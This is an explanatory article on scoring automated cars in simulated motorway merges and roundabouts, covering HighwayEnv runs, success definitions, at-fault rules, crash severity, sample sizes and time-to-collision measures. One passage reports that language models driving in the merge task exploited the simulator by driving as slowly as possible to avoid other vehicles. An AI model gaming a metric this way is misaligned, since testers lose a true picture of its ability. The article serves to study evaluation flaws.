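# Safety and Efficiency Scores for Autonomous Merging and Roundabout Driving in Simulation

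## How a simulated merge or roundabout test works

Automated cars have to join moving traffic at places such as motorway ramps and roundabouts. Researchers often test this skill in simulation, where they can repeat the same junction hundreds of times without risk of injury. The simulator records positions and speeds during each run. Testers use these records to compute a safety score and an efficiency score, or a single score that combines the two, and then compare driving systems by their scores.

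The *ego vehicle* is the automated car under test. The *background traffic* is the simulated vehicles around it, which a model controls. A *run* (called an "episode" in many papers) is one simulated drive from a starting state until completion, a collision or the time limit.

### Joining a stream of traffic

A driver on a ramp has to pick a gap in the nearest lane, get close to the speed of the cars ahead of and behind the gap, and move over before the ramp ends. Under Britain's Highway Code, in *Motorways (253 to 274)*, the joining driver gives priority to traffic already on the motorway and matches speed to fit into the left-hand lane. The same rules forbid stopping on the slip road except in an emergency or on instruction. A car accelerating from a stop at 2.5 m/s² needs 12 seconds and 180 metres to reach 30 m/s (about 67 mph).

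Roundabouts are slower, typically 15 to 25 mph according to NCHRP's *Guide for Roundabouts* (2023), the American design manual. Entering drivers yield to circulating traffic and wait for a sufficient gap, a rule the United Kingdom adopted in 1966. Older American traffic circles gave priority to entering cars, and queues inside the circle frequently blocked the entries upstream. Once in, the driver keeps to a lane, watches for vehicles cutting across to the next exit, then signals and leaves. The Highway Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)* adds that other drivers on the roundabout may signal wrongly or not at all, so an entering driver can end up waiting for a car that is about to leave.

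Real drivers don't strictly follow the yield rule either. *Investigating the role of exiting vehicles and turn indicator usage*, a study of single-lane roundabouts in Vermont, New York and Alaska, notes that earlier researchers saw some drivers share or give up their priority and others force a gap. It also cites Gårder's finding that about one in 50 of the drivers who stopped at the yield line had nobody to yield to.

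Merges and roundabout entries are hard to score because the outcome depends partly on other drivers. A driver who pulls out into a tight gap may avoid a crash only because the approaching car brakes. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) tests this situation with an ego vehicle that enters from the ramp and must infer whether the approaching car will yield. The paper's own planner had no collisions in 20 runs. Three rival planners collided in 15 to 25 percent of theirs, which the paper attributes to overly optimistic predictions. In 20 runs, that is a difference of three crashes versus five, so the ranking among the rivals means little. If every approaching car had yielded, the rivals might well have looked just as safe as the paper's planner, and perhaps quicker.

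Waiting is safe but inefficient. In *Z-Merge* (2025), a study of ramp merging with traffic information sent by radio, the method with the fewest collisions only adjusts the gaps between vehicles and never changes lanes. Its collision rate stayed at or below 0.11 percent, while the rate for the paper's proposed method fell to 2.66 percent. *Z-Merge* also reports efficiency and success rate, which readers need to tell whether a method is being cautious or failing to merge.

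### One run in HighwayEnv

Many papers on learned driving use HighwayEnv, an open-source, two-dimensional traffic simulator that the Farama Foundation maintains. Its merge and roundabout tasks are small enough to describe completely.

The merge task has a two-lane main road 460 metres long. A ramp runs beside it, bends in, lies directly alongside the right-hand lane from 230 to 310 metres, and ends at an obstacle. An older copy of the source code from the Farama Foundation places five vehicles on it:

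| Vehicle | Lane | Position | Starting speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle | right | 30 m | 30 m/s |
| Background car | right | 70 m | 31 m/s |
| Background car | left | 90 m | 29 m/s |
| Background car | left | 5 m | 31.5 m/s |
| Background car | ramp | 110 m | 20 m/s, aiming for 30 |

The ego vehicle would reach the shared stretch after 6.7 seconds at its starting speed. The ramp car would get there after 6 seconds at 20 m/s, and somewhat sooner as it speeds up. The two will therefore arrive close together unless the ego vehicle slows down or moves into the left lane, where a car 25 metres behind is closing at 1.5 m/s.

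The run then proceeds in one-second turns, using a loop shared by every HighwayEnv task and shown in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.common.abstract*. Each turn begins with an observation. The Farama Foundation's *Observations* describes the default, a table of the positions and velocities of five vehicles, with the ego vehicle in the first row. This default table leaves out vehicles behind the ego vehicle, so it omits the car approaching in the left lane.

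Next the driving program picks an action. The Farama Foundation's *Actions* lists five: change lane left, change lane right, go faster, go slower, or carry on. Built-in controllers turn the choice into steering and throttle. The simulator holds that choice for one second, divided into 15 steps. In each step it moves the background cars too, using their own driving model. At the end of the second it returns a new observation, a reward, two flags that show whether the run is over, and a log entry. The log entry holds the ego vehicle's speed, whether it has crashed, its action and the separate parts of the reward.

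A merge run ends when the ego vehicle crashes or passes the 370-metre mark. At a steady 30 m/s, the vehicle takes 12 decisions to pass the mark. The task has no time limit.

In the merge task, the ego vehicle starts on the main road and a background car does the merging, which matters when reading a results table. The Farama Foundation's *Merge* page states that the agent should keep its speed high "while making room for the vehicles" coming from the ramp. Yet the one-line summary in the Farama Foundation's *Environments* describes the same task as merging onto a highway from an on-ramp. The confusion also appears in a research paper, *HanoiWorld* (2026), which evaluates a learned driving controller on the task and describes it as the agent switching from one branch of road to another.

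The two roles test different skills. An ego vehicle on the ramp has to find a gap, and it can fail without a collision by running out of ramp. An ego vehicle on the main road has priority and reaches the finish line if it just keeps driving, so the task measures how well it accommodates the merging vehicle. A crash may be partly due to that vehicle's driving model. Readers can infer almost nothing about one role from a 2 percent collision rate in the other. Foretellix, a company that sells test software for automated driving, keeps the roles distinct by giving them separate entries in its scenario library, *ego merge at highway* and *vehicle merge at highway entry*. If a paper uses only the word "merge", readers have to look up the ego vehicle's starting lane to know which role was tested.

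The vehicles' roles are clearer in the roundabout task than in the merge task, but what counts as finishing is less clear. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.roundabout_env* sets out a roundabout with four arms and two circulating lanes, with radii of 20 and 24 metres. Traffic drives on the right. The ego vehicle approaches from the south at 8 m/s, bound for the north exit. Three background cars start on the circle, upstream of the ego vehicle's entry, and a fourth comes in from the east. These four cars start at about 16 m/s (36 mph), with random variation in position, speed and destination from run to run. That speed is well above the American manual's typical range, and on a 20-metre radius it implies a sideways acceleration greater than gravity, which ordinary tyres would not hold. The ego vehicle follows its route automatically and chooses only its lane and one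 of three target speeds (0, 8 or 16 m/s), according to the Farama Foundation's *Roundabout* page. Each run has a time limit of 11 seconds.

The 11-second limit leaves little time to get through the roundabout. The approach is about 25 metres and the arc to the north exit another 46 to 55, depending on the lane, so a car that holds 8 m/s leaves the circle after nine or ten seconds. If it stops for three seconds to let traffic by and then returns to 8 m/s, the run ends while it is still in the circle. A run ends on a crash or at 11 seconds, and the code doesn't check whether the ego vehicle reached its exit. HighwayEnv's intersection task does end on arrival, as the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.intersection_env* shows.

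Papers that use the roundabout task often describe it as if taking the exit counted toward success. In *New Spiking Architecture for Multi-Modal Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the ego vehicle "must" merge, circulate and leave through the designated lane. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) does measure this, by requiring the car to leave at the second exit and reporting task completion. Testers therefore often have to add their own definition of success.

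The Farama Foundation's *Neighbour vehicles* explains that before version 1.12, background cars overlooked vehicles on the next segment of road, even ones directly ahead. As a result, they crashed more than they should have. The foundation's *Release Notes* (2026) date the fix to July 2026. The corrected tasks are merge-v1 and roundabout-v1, and the v0 tasks keep the old behaviour so that researchers can reproduce earlier results.

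### From log to score

The tester turns the log into a published number in several steps, each of which requires a choice. The first is to label the run's outcome as a collision, a completion or a timeout.

A tester can also measure how close a collision-free run came to a collision by computing a *near-miss indicator* from the vehicles' movements. The best known is time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would collide if both kept their current speed and direction. HighwayEnv's standard log entry doesn't include a near-miss indicator, so the tester has to save the vehicles' positions and velocities and calculate one.

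Third, the tester converts each measurement into points, because seconds and metres per second can't be added together. Fourth, they combine the points into a *composite score*, a single number that covers several measures of safety, efficiency and sometimes comfort. Finally, they average the composite scores across runs.

Suppose a benchmark gives a safety score of 1 when the smallest time to collision is 5 seconds or more, falling linearly to 0 at zero seconds. Its efficiency score rises linearly from 0 at an average speed of 20 m/s to 1 at 30 m/s, and the overall score weights the two equally. In one run, the ego vehicle gets through with a smallest time to collision of 4 seconds and an average speed of 27 m/s, so it scores 0.8 for safety, 0.7 for efficiency and 0.75 overall. In another, it averages 29 m/s before crashing, so it scores 0 for safety, 0.9 for efficiency and 0.45 overall.

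The average of the two runs is 0.60, but the same driving would get a different average if the benchmark handled crashes differently. If it set the whole score of a crashed run to zero, the average would be 0.375. If it left crashed runs out, the average would be 0.75 and would not reflect the crash at all.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested the open-source driving software Autoware.Universe in 120 runs of entering a roundabout. The paper labelled 8 runs as collisions and placed each run's indicators on a scale from ultra-conservative to aggressive, with +5 for a collision. The software failed the test because of its 6.7 percent collision rate, and the indicators help explain that result.

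### Reward and score

After every decision, HighwayEnv returns a number called the *reward*, which is used for training. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and gradually shifts toward those that bring more reward. The reward is different from the *score*, which a tester computes afterwards to judge how the finished program drives, though both can use the same quantities.

According to the Farama Foundation's *Rewards* page, HighwayEnv's developers keep its reward as simple as possible, mostly speed minus a penalty for collisions. They acknowledge that it is not a standard of good driving. They deliberately leave out goals such as a safe following distance, hoping that a program will learn to keep its distance because the car ahead might brake. They also forbid negative rewards, because a program that expects to lose points every second may learn to crash early to end the run.

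Rewarding every second of driving is sensible for training, but it skews the total reward as a grade because longer runs earn more. Under the merge task's default weights, an uneventful second in the right-hand lane earns 1 at top speed and about 0.89 at 20 m/s. The top-speed drive takes 12 decisions and earns about 12 in total. A drive at 20 m/s takes about 17 decisions and earns about 15, leaving aside a small penalty for holding up the ramp car. The slower drive therefore gets the higher total, even though the task's stated aim is to keep speed high.

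Reward formulas also differ between papers. HighwayEnv's defaults deduct a little for each lane change, while the formula in *New Spiking Architecture for Multi-Modal Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicles* includes a bonus for a successful or efficient one. Average rewards from these two formulas can't be compared, even on the same road. *HanoiWorld* reports average reward over its evaluation runs alongside a collision rate, which is much easier to interpret.

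*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) separates the quantities more carefully. It lists the number of collisions and the final return (the reward summed over a run) for training, and the collision rate, average reward and success rate for merging or exiting for the finished program. The five separate columns let a reader see whether a program crashed often while learning but drove well afterwards, or had a high return but seldom completed a merge.

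## Counting collisions, completions and timeouts

A run can end in a collision, a completion or a timeout, and papers disagree about which of these endings to call a success.

### Definitions of success

The loosest definition of success requires only a collision-free run, in which the ego vehicle hits nothing before the run ends. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (Anvar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition for HighwayEnv's merge and highway tasks.

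A stricter definition counts only clean arrivals, in which the car reaches its destination in time without a collision. In *VectorWorld* (2026), a run can end in a collision, a departure from the route, a timeout or a completed route, and only a completed route counts as a success. In *Zero-shot Transfer Learning of Driving Policy via Socially Adversarial Traffic Flow*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2023) test merges and roundabouts and require the car to clear the stretch where the paths meet within the time limit. They warn that "Safety is not always equal to Success", because a car can sit in that stretch until time runs out without hitting anything.

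A third definition counts a car as having arrived even if it collided on the way. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, where completion rate is the share of cars that get within 2 metres of their goal, with or without a collision. *DriveMind* (2025) uses a route completion rate for reaching the goal and a separate success rate for reaching it without a collision.

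Arrivals and clean arrivals, meaning those without a collision, differ only if the simulator lets a car drive on after a crash. HighwayEnv ends the run after a crash, so every arrival there is clean. The simulator that Cornelisse and colleagues use evidently lets cars drive on, since one program collided in 2.7 percent of its runs and still covered 100.0 percent of its route on average.

When a run includes several automated cars, the tester also has to decide which of them must arrive. *IntNet* (2026), which tests cooperating cars in lane merging, counts a run as an arrival only if all of them reach their destinations, and as a collision if any of them crashes.

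### A car that waits at the roundabout

In HighwayEnv's 11-second roundabout task, the ego vehicle can choose a target speed of zero. If a program does this at its first decision and keeps that target, gentle braking of 1.3 m/s² is enough to stop the car before the circle. No background car starts behind it, and it stays at the entry until the episode times out.

The task has no finish line, so the table assumes that the tester adds one where the ego vehicle leaves the circle. It compares the parked car with three other drivers. The last column also assumes that the tester has changed the code so that a run continues after a crash.

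| Driver | Collision-free | Clean arrival | Arrival, whatever it hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at the entry and stays there | success | failure | failure |
| Waits three seconds, then drives at 8 m/s | success | failure | failure |
| Holds 8 m/s and meets nobody | success | success | success |
| Holds 8 m/s, clips a car and carries on | failure | failure | success |

Over 100 runs, the parked car would have a success rate of 100 percent by the collision-free definition and 0 percent by the other two. Its collision rate, the number of runs with a collision divided by all runs, would be zero. *HanoiWorld* reports collision rate as its safety figure for the merge and roundabout tasks.

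HighwayEnv's reward is hardly stricter. Under the default weights in the Farama Foundation's code, a car gets 0.83 points for each second it stands still and 0.92 for each second it drives at 8 m/s. Over eleven seconds, that adds up to 9.2 points for standing still and 10.1 for driving steadily, while a car that crashes in its fifth second gets fewer than 4. A program that is bad at finding gaps can therefore score well by standing still.

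The car that waits three seconds is the more troubling case because it gives way and then goes, as a driver at a roundabout should, yet it gets the same three labels as the car that never moves. Only a longer time limit separates them. *New Spiking Architecture for Multi-Modal Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicles* describes a roundabout task that ends on a collision, on a successful exit or after 40 seconds. With that limit, the car that waits has ample time to exit, while the car that never moves still times out.

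Whether a run counts as completed also depends on where the finish line is. The ego vehicle's planned route continues for more than 20 metres past the circle, and a car holding 8 m/s needs about 12 seconds to reach its end. If the tester put the finish line there and kept the 11-second limit, even that car would time out.

### Failures without contact

Ranking driving programs by collisions alone can place one that barely moves above one that completes most of its routes. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 programs on ten routes in CARLA, an open-source 3D driving simulator. One of them, VLM-RM, had no collisions in any test run, but it averaged 0.08 km/h, covered 3.6 metres per route and completed no routes. The paper's own program completed 57 percent of its routes and had 0.20 collisions per route.

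Huang and colleagues end a run as "stuck" when the car stays below 1 km/h for more than 90 seconds, and they also end a run when the car strays more than 3 metres from the centre of its lane. These endings can outnumber crashes. VLM-RL, an earlier program by the same group, reached its destination on 40 percent of routes and collided on 10 percent, so about half of its runs ended without an arrival or a collision.

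*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes a standoff that began when its driving program pulled out to pass a vehicle while another came the other way. Both cars braked in time, and then neither moved again. The paper's results table has separate columns for blocked cars, timeouts and collisions. A benchmark without a column for blocked cars has to count this standoff as a timeout, which makes it look the same as slow driving. *TASC* (2026), a study of service robots moving through crowds, calls the timeout rate the standard proxy for freezing, though it doesn't measure freezing directly. *VectorWorld* also reports how far along its route the car got, which separates a car that stalled at the start from one that nearly finished.

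Another remedy is to count collisions per kilometre. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, one rival had a collision rate of 8.3 percent during training, against 19 percent for their own program, but it covered only 14 metres per run while theirs covered 1,347. They report 131 collisions per kilometre for the rival and 1.6 for their own program. Dividing the average collision rates by the average distances gives roughly 6 and 0.14, so the reported figures must come from a different way of averaging. The rival has more collisions per kilometre by either calculation. *Driving on Memory* (2026) plots the share of collision-free routes against distance travelled instead of time, explicitly to avoid rewarding slow drivers.

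Collisions per kilometre is undefined for a car that never sets off, because it has zero collisions over zero kilometres, so a tester still needs the arrival rate.

### Who was at fault

Some of the most careful counts come from recent work on self-play, in which a program learns to drive among copies of itself. Cornelisse and colleagues tested such programs in 10,000 nine-second scenes of recorded human traffic. Their main score is how often a vehicle reaches its destination without colliding or leaving the road. They also report collisions, at-fault collisions, off-road runs and progress along the route.

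SMART, a program trained to imitate 52 days of recorded driving, collided in only 4.4 percent of runs and left the road in only 1.1 percent, but its score was 0.654. The separate columns therefore show that at least 29 percent of its runs ended short of the goal without a collision or leaving the road. The goal is the spot that the human driver had reached by the end of the recording, so some of these runs may have been safe but slower than the human's.

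The at-fault column exists because the other vehicles replay their recorded movements and cannot react. If the ego vehicle drives more slowly than the human did, the recorded car behind may run into it. Cornelisse and colleagues use a rule from another benchmark, NAVSIM, under which the ego vehicle is at fault only if the other vehicle is in front of it at impact and the ego vehicle is moving toward it.

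Counting only at-fault collisions can reverse a ranking based on all collisions. A program trained by self-play alone collided in 2.7 percent of runs and was at fault in 2.1 percent. A version that also learned from ten minutes of human driving collided in 3.9 percent of runs but was at fault in only 1.4 percent. The paper reports uncertainties of 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points for these figures, so neither difference is decisive.

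For merges and roundabouts, the rule has a serious flaw because it excuses the ego vehicle from the collisions a tester would most want to attribute to a bad entry. If the ego vehicle leaves a ramp for a gap that is too short and the car behind runs into it, the collision does not count against the ego vehicle because the other vehicle is behind. The same happens when the ego vehicle pulls onto a roundabout and a circulating car hits its side. The rule can also be too harsh. Cornelisse and colleagues note that some recorded cars cut in so abruptly that the ego vehicle had almost no physical chance of avoiding them.

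When there are few collisions, researchers can watch each one. Sisask and colleagues reviewed the 15 vehicle collisions of one program in CARLA. Five were apparently not the program's fault. Background cars rear-ended its car three times and hit it head-on once in its own lane, and in one run it was already touching another vehicle at the start. Two other collisions came from failing to yield at a four-way stop, and three from overtaking in the oncoming lane. The remaining five were side-swipes, for which the researchers don't assign blame.

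Even a fair at-fault collision rate is incomplete without a measure of how often vehicles arrive. *CounterPlay* (2026), another self-play study, reports at-fault collisions, off-road runs and completions separately. In ordinary conditions, a deliberately cautious variant had fewer at-fault collisions than the paper's main program but a substantially lower overall score.

### How hard the car hit

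A collision rate treats a scrape and a wreck alike. The usual measure of severity is the change in velocity, written Δv: how much the impact suddenly speeds up or slows down the vehicle. It is one of the strongest predictors of injury in crashes between vehicles. Cornelisse and colleagues compute it for the ego vehicle as

Δv = (1 + e) × closing speed × m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)

m₁ is the mass of the ego vehicle, m₂ is the mass of whatever it collides with, and the closing speed is how fast the two approached each other along the line between their centres. The constant e, set at 0.1, allows for a slight bounce. If two 1,500 kg cars collide at a closing speed of 10 m/s, each has a Δv of 5.5 m/s, or about 12 mph.

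Judged by impact speed, the human data helped more than the collision rates alone would show. In the program trained only by self-play, 23.3 percent of at-fault collisions exceeded 15 mph, above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially. Adding a little human driving data to the training cut that share to 2.0 percent and the worst impact from 14.8 to 7.4 m/s.

The formula describes the effect on the ego vehicle and its occupants. If the same car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s, its Δv is about 0.5 m/s, barely above Waymo's 1 mph threshold for reporting collisions. A tester whose roundabout has crossings needs another measure for harm to pedestrians.

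Some papers instead report collision speed, meaning the ego vehicle's own speed at impact. A stationary car that a lorry hits at 50 km/h has a collision speed of zero, even if the crash is severe. The averaging can also mislead. Huang and colleagues' training average counts every moment without a collision as zero, while their test average includes only actual collisions. Their program's collision speed is therefore 0.004 km/h in training and 1.75 km/h in testing. They warn readers not to compare the two figures, yet they take a rival program's training figure of 0.04 km/h as a sign that it collides only at very low speeds, although its collisions in testing averaged 7 km/h.

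### How many runs are enough

In the merge task, Anvar and colleagues compared Gemma3-12B, a language model that chose the driving actions directly, with a program trained by reinforcement learning. The language model finished 75 of 100 runs without a collision, and the trained program finished 73. For a success rate p over n independent runs, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives a range of 67 to 83 percent for the language model and 64 to 82 percent for the trained program. The 2-point difference has a margin of error of 12 points, so 100 runs each are too few to determine which one crashes less often. Each would need about 3,700 runs for a 2-point difference to exceed the margin of error.

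The trained program drove faster, though, scoring 0.74 on a speed scale from 0 (20 m/s) to 1 (30 m/s), while the language model scored 0.14. The paper concludes that success rate alone isn't enough, and notes that the language models it tested exploited a limitation of the simulator, where driving as slowly as possible reduces encounters with other vehicles.

More runs narrow the margin. *TASC* used 10,000 runs for each crowd size and reports margins within 1 point. Testers often run many copies of a simulator side by side for a fixed time, and each copy starts a new run as soon as the last one ends. Suppose half of all runs crash after 5 seconds and the other half arrive after 20. If the tester stops every copy at 20 seconds and counts the finished runs, about 65 percent will be crashes, because only the copies that crashed early had time for more runs. *TASC* avoids this error by counting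 only the first run in each copy.

The margin above shrinks to zero when there are no collisions, so a tester needs a different formula. If the true collision rate is p, the chance of n runs without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. So after n runs without a collision, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule for samples of more than 30 to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

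A hundred runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of 3 percent. The planner mentioned earlier, which had no collisions in 20 merges, could have a true rate of up to 14 percent by the exact formula. The lowest observed rate among the other planners was 15 percent.

The same arithmetic applies to distance. To show that a car crashes less than 3 times per million miles, a tester needs about a million miles without a crash. A single crash raises the requirement to about 1.6 million. This target is lenient, since *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites one police-reported crash per 800,000 km for American drivers, or about 2 per million miles. A run of HighwayEnv's merge task covers 340 metres, so a million miles would take 4.7 million runs.

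### Seeds and repeated runs

All these margins assume independent runs, but simulated runs often aren't independent. A simulator draws starting positions and speeds from a random number generator started from a number called the *seed*, so runs with the same seed begin with the same traffic.

Anvar and colleagues set the seed of each test run to the run's number, so every program faced the same 100 starts and a reader could compare the programs run by run. For example, the trained program and the language model might both crash from 20 of the starts, the trained program alone from 7 others, and the language model alone from 5. Only those last 12 runs would distinguish the two, and a split of 7 to 5 could be chance. Comparing run by run would still shrink the margin of error on the difference in crash rates from 12 percentage points to 7, because luck in the choice of starts affects both programs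 equally. This comparison requires results for each run, and most papers publish only totals.

Repeating a starting case adds less information than running a new one. In the roundabout test of Autoware.Universe, the testers ran 40 starting cases three times each, and all 8 collisions in the 120 runs came from 4 of those cases. Zhang and colleagues prepared 200 cases per road layout and ran each with ten seeds. Their significance tests treat the resulting 2,000 runs as independent samples, so their p-values probably understate the uncertainty somewhat.

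Training also depends on a random seed, and the same learning method can produce a good driver from one seed and a poor one from another. Repeated tests of one trained program can't reveal this variation. Anvar and colleagues trained their reinforcement-learning program with a single seed, so the 73 percent applies only to that program. *IntNet* uses three seeds. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* evaluates its merging programs over ten independent runs of 100 drives each.

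Huang and colleagues also used three seeds. Their program had a success rate of 57 percent (standard deviation 15 points) and 0.20 collisions per route (standard deviation 0.26). The runner-up completed 50 percent of its routes (standard deviation 10 points). With three seeds each, the difference in success rate could easily be due to chance.

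## Time to collision, headway and required braking in a merge

A few hundred runs often contain too few collisions to show which of two driving programs is safer, so testers also use near-miss indicators. For merges, they mostly use time to collision, headway and required braking. The basic form of each can be calculated from just the gap between two cars and their speeds.

### Three formulas

*Time to collision* (TTC), which Hayward introduced in 1972, is the time until two cars would collide if both kept their present speed and direction. *Time headway* is the number of seconds the rear car needs to reach the point where the front car is now. *Required deceleration* is the constant braking with which the rear car would just avoid a collision. Many papers call it the deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC).

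TTC = gap / closing speed

time headway = gap / speed of the rear car

required deceleration = (closing speed)² / (2 × gap)

The closing speed is the rear car's speed minus the front car's. If it is zero or negative, TTC is infinite and the required deceleration is zero. The third formula follows from mechanics. A rear car that brakes at a steady rate a removes a closing speed v in v/a seconds, and the gap shrinks by v²/(2a) in that time. The cars just avoid touching if that distance equals the initial gap. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021), a review of such indicators, gives an equivalent formula for a front car that holds its speed.

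Suppose the ego vehicle leaves a ramp at 20 m/s, 25 metres ahead of a car doing 30 m/s. The closing speed is 10 m/s, so TTC is 2.5 seconds and the required deceleration is 2 m/s², which is gentle braking. That is enough only if the driver behind brakes at once. If that driver takes a second to react, the gap shrinks to 15 metres and the required deceleration rises to 3.3 m/s². After two seconds it is 10 m/s², more than most cars can manage.

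The table compares this slow entry with two other merges. The car behind is doing 30 m/s in all of them.

| Merge | Gap | Ego vehicle's speed | TTC | Headway | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow entry | 25 m | 20 m/s | 2.5 s | 0.83 s | 2.0 m/s² |
| Tight entry at matching speed | 5 m | 30 m/s | infinite | 0.17 s | 0 |
| Entry from near standstill | 60 m | 5 m/s | 2.4 s | 2.0 s | 5.2 m/s² |

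TTC is almost the same for the slow entry and the entry from near standstill, but the second requires more than twice as much braking. Required deceleration equals the closing speed divided by twice the TTC, so at the same TTC a faster approach needs harder braking. Headway ranks these two merges in the opposite order from required braking because it doesn't depend on the front car's speed.

The tight entry looks perfectly safe by TTC and required deceleration, and only the headway of 0.17 seconds indicates the risk. If the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² and the driver behind takes a second to react, the gap by then is 3 metres and the closing speed is 4 m/s. The driver behind then has to brake at 6.7 m/s² to avoid a collision.

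Several countries use headway in their traffic rules. According to *Criticality Metrics* (Westhofen, 2026), an online companion to the review, Germany recommends 1.8 seconds and fines drivers below 0.9, Sweden recommends 3 seconds and fines them below 1, and Austria recommends 2 seconds and fines them below 0.4. The slow entry's headway of 0.83 seconds would fall below the German and Swedish thresholds for fines but not the Austrian one.

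Headway also depends on where a paper measures it from. *Reinterpreting Safety Thresholds as Neuron Spiking Thresholds* (2026) defines it from the rear of one vehicle to the front of the next, as in the table. Measuring from front bumper to front bumper adds a car length. For a 5-metre car, this would double the tight entry's headway to 0.33 seconds.

### When the drivers change speed

The constant-speed assumption describes a merge poorly because the ego vehicle is usually still accelerating when it enters, and the driver behind may already be slowing down.

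Suppose the ego vehicle in the slow entry accelerates at 2.5 m/s² and the car behind holds 30 m/s. TTC at the start is 2.5 seconds, but the cars never collide. After four seconds, both are travelling at 30 m/s, 5 metres apart, as in the tight entry.

| Seconds after entry | Gap | Closing speed | TTC | Headway | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 m | 10 m/s | 2.5 s | 0.83 s | 2.0 m/s² |
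| 1 | 16.3 m | 7.5 m/s | 2.2 s | 0.54 s | 1.7 m/s² |
| 2 | 10 m | 5 m/s | 2.0 s | 0.33 s | 1.3 m/s² |
| 3 | 6.3 m | 2.5 m/s | 2.5 s | 0.21 s | 0.5 m/s² |
| 4 | 5 m | 0 | infinite | 0.17 s | 0 |

The situation improves throughout when measured by required deceleration but worsens throughout when measured by headway. Time to collision (TTC) falls and then rises.

*Modified TTC* assumes that both cars keep their present acceleration instead of their present speed. For this merge it is infinite from the start, since the cars never meet. If the ego vehicle accelerated at only 1.5 m/s², modified TTC would be 3.3 seconds, and if it had to brake at 2 m/s² for a queue ahead, modified TTC would be 2.1 seconds. Ordinary TTC at the moment of entry is 2.5 seconds in all three cases. Modified TTC is clearly the better forecast here, although drivers don't hold a steady acceleration for long. It also doesn't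 show that the merge will end with a 5-metre gap at motorway speed.

### Paths that meet at an angle

Guo, Xie and Keyvan-Ekbatani (2022), in *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes*, list two shortcomings of ordinary TTC. It doesn't capture the risk of a tiny gap with no closing speed, as in the tight entry, and it assumes both cars are in the same lane. An ego vehicle that is still on the ramp and drifting toward a car beside it has no TTC to that car in the ordinary sense.

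More generally, TTC can be defined as the time until the two cars are first predicted to be in the same place at the same moment. This works badly if the software treats each car as a single point because, as Westhofen and colleagues note, two points on crossing paths are hardly ever in the same place at the same instant. TTC is then infinite in many scenes where real cars, which have length and width, might well collide.

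Guo and colleagues' solution is a two-dimensional TTC, which splits the motion into a part along the road and a part across it. For two cars of the same size:

TTC along the road = (front-to-front distance − car length) / closing speed along the road

TTC across the road = (sideways distance between centre lines − car width) / closing speed across the road

The first value counts only if the cars would overlap sideways at that moment, which would be a rear-end collision. The second counts only if they would overlap lengthwise, which would be a sideswipe. A value that doesn't count is set to infinity, and the two-dimensional TTC is the smaller of the two values.

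In the slow entry, suppose the ego vehicle is still in the ramp lane, with its centre line 3.5 metres from that of the car behind. Both cars are 5 metres long and 2 metres wide. If the ego vehicle moves sideways at 1 m/s, the centre lines are 1 metre apart when the car behind catches up after 2.5 seconds, so the formula predicts a rear-end collision. If it moves sideways at 0.5 m/s, the centre lines are still 2.25 metres apart at that moment, and the faster car begins to pass with a sideways gap of 25 centimetres. That gap closes at 3 seconds, while the cars are side by side, so the formula predicts a sideswipe at that time.

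These formulas assume that both vehicles point the same way. Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues (2025), in *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles*, consider this assumption reasonable for a long, gradual lane change but not for a short one or for a roundabout. Their version first converts the front vehicle's dimensions and velocity to the rear vehicle's frame of reference, and they also offer a variant that assumes constant acceleration. In 30 simulated cut-ins by an articulated lorry, their measures identified 14 of 15 sideswipes, while the existing formula identified 7. The benefit for ordinary cars is probably smaller, because a car's length and width differ less than a lorry's.

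The choice of formula can matter even when a collision is close. In their review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, Salah, Li and Wang (2026) cite a finding that one-dimensional TTC can be off by roughly 20 percent for values below 1.5 seconds. That error of up to 0.3 seconds is enough to move a merge across a threshold. They conclude that no single indicator is valid everywhere. For vehicles whose paths cross, as at a roundabout entry, testers often use post-encroachment time instead, which is the time between one vehicle leaving the shared patch of road and the other entering it.

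### Reducing a run to one number

TTC has a value for every nearby vehicle at every moment of a run, so a tester has to summarise it, most commonly by taking the minimum. In the four-second merge above, the minimum is 2.0 seconds. A tester who takes the value at the moment of merging would report 2.5 seconds, because TTC kept falling after the ego vehicle entered.

*Time-exposed TTC* is the total time that TTC spends below a threshold. For this run, it is 3.2 seconds with a 3-second threshold and zero with a 1.5-second threshold. *Time-integrated TTC* also accounts for how far TTC falls below the threshold, by adding up the shortfall over time. With the 3-second threshold, it is about 2.5 s² (seconds of shortfall multiplied by seconds of exposure).

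A run in which TTC drops to 0.5 seconds for one second and is otherwise above 3 seconds has a time-exposed TTC of only 1 second, less than a third of the four-second merge's. Its time-integrated TTC is the same as the merge's, 2.5 s². Judged by its minimum TTC of 0.5 seconds, it is far more dangerous than the merge, and most drivers would surely agree in this case. But minimum TTC, unlike time-exposed TTC, doesn't distinguish a brief scare from ten seconds of tailgating.

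Time under a threshold also depends on the run's duration. Dividing by the duration removes that dependence, but a tester could then improve the figure by adding empty road at the end. For example, 3.2 seconds of exposure is 32 percent of a 10-second run but 8 percent of a 40-second one.

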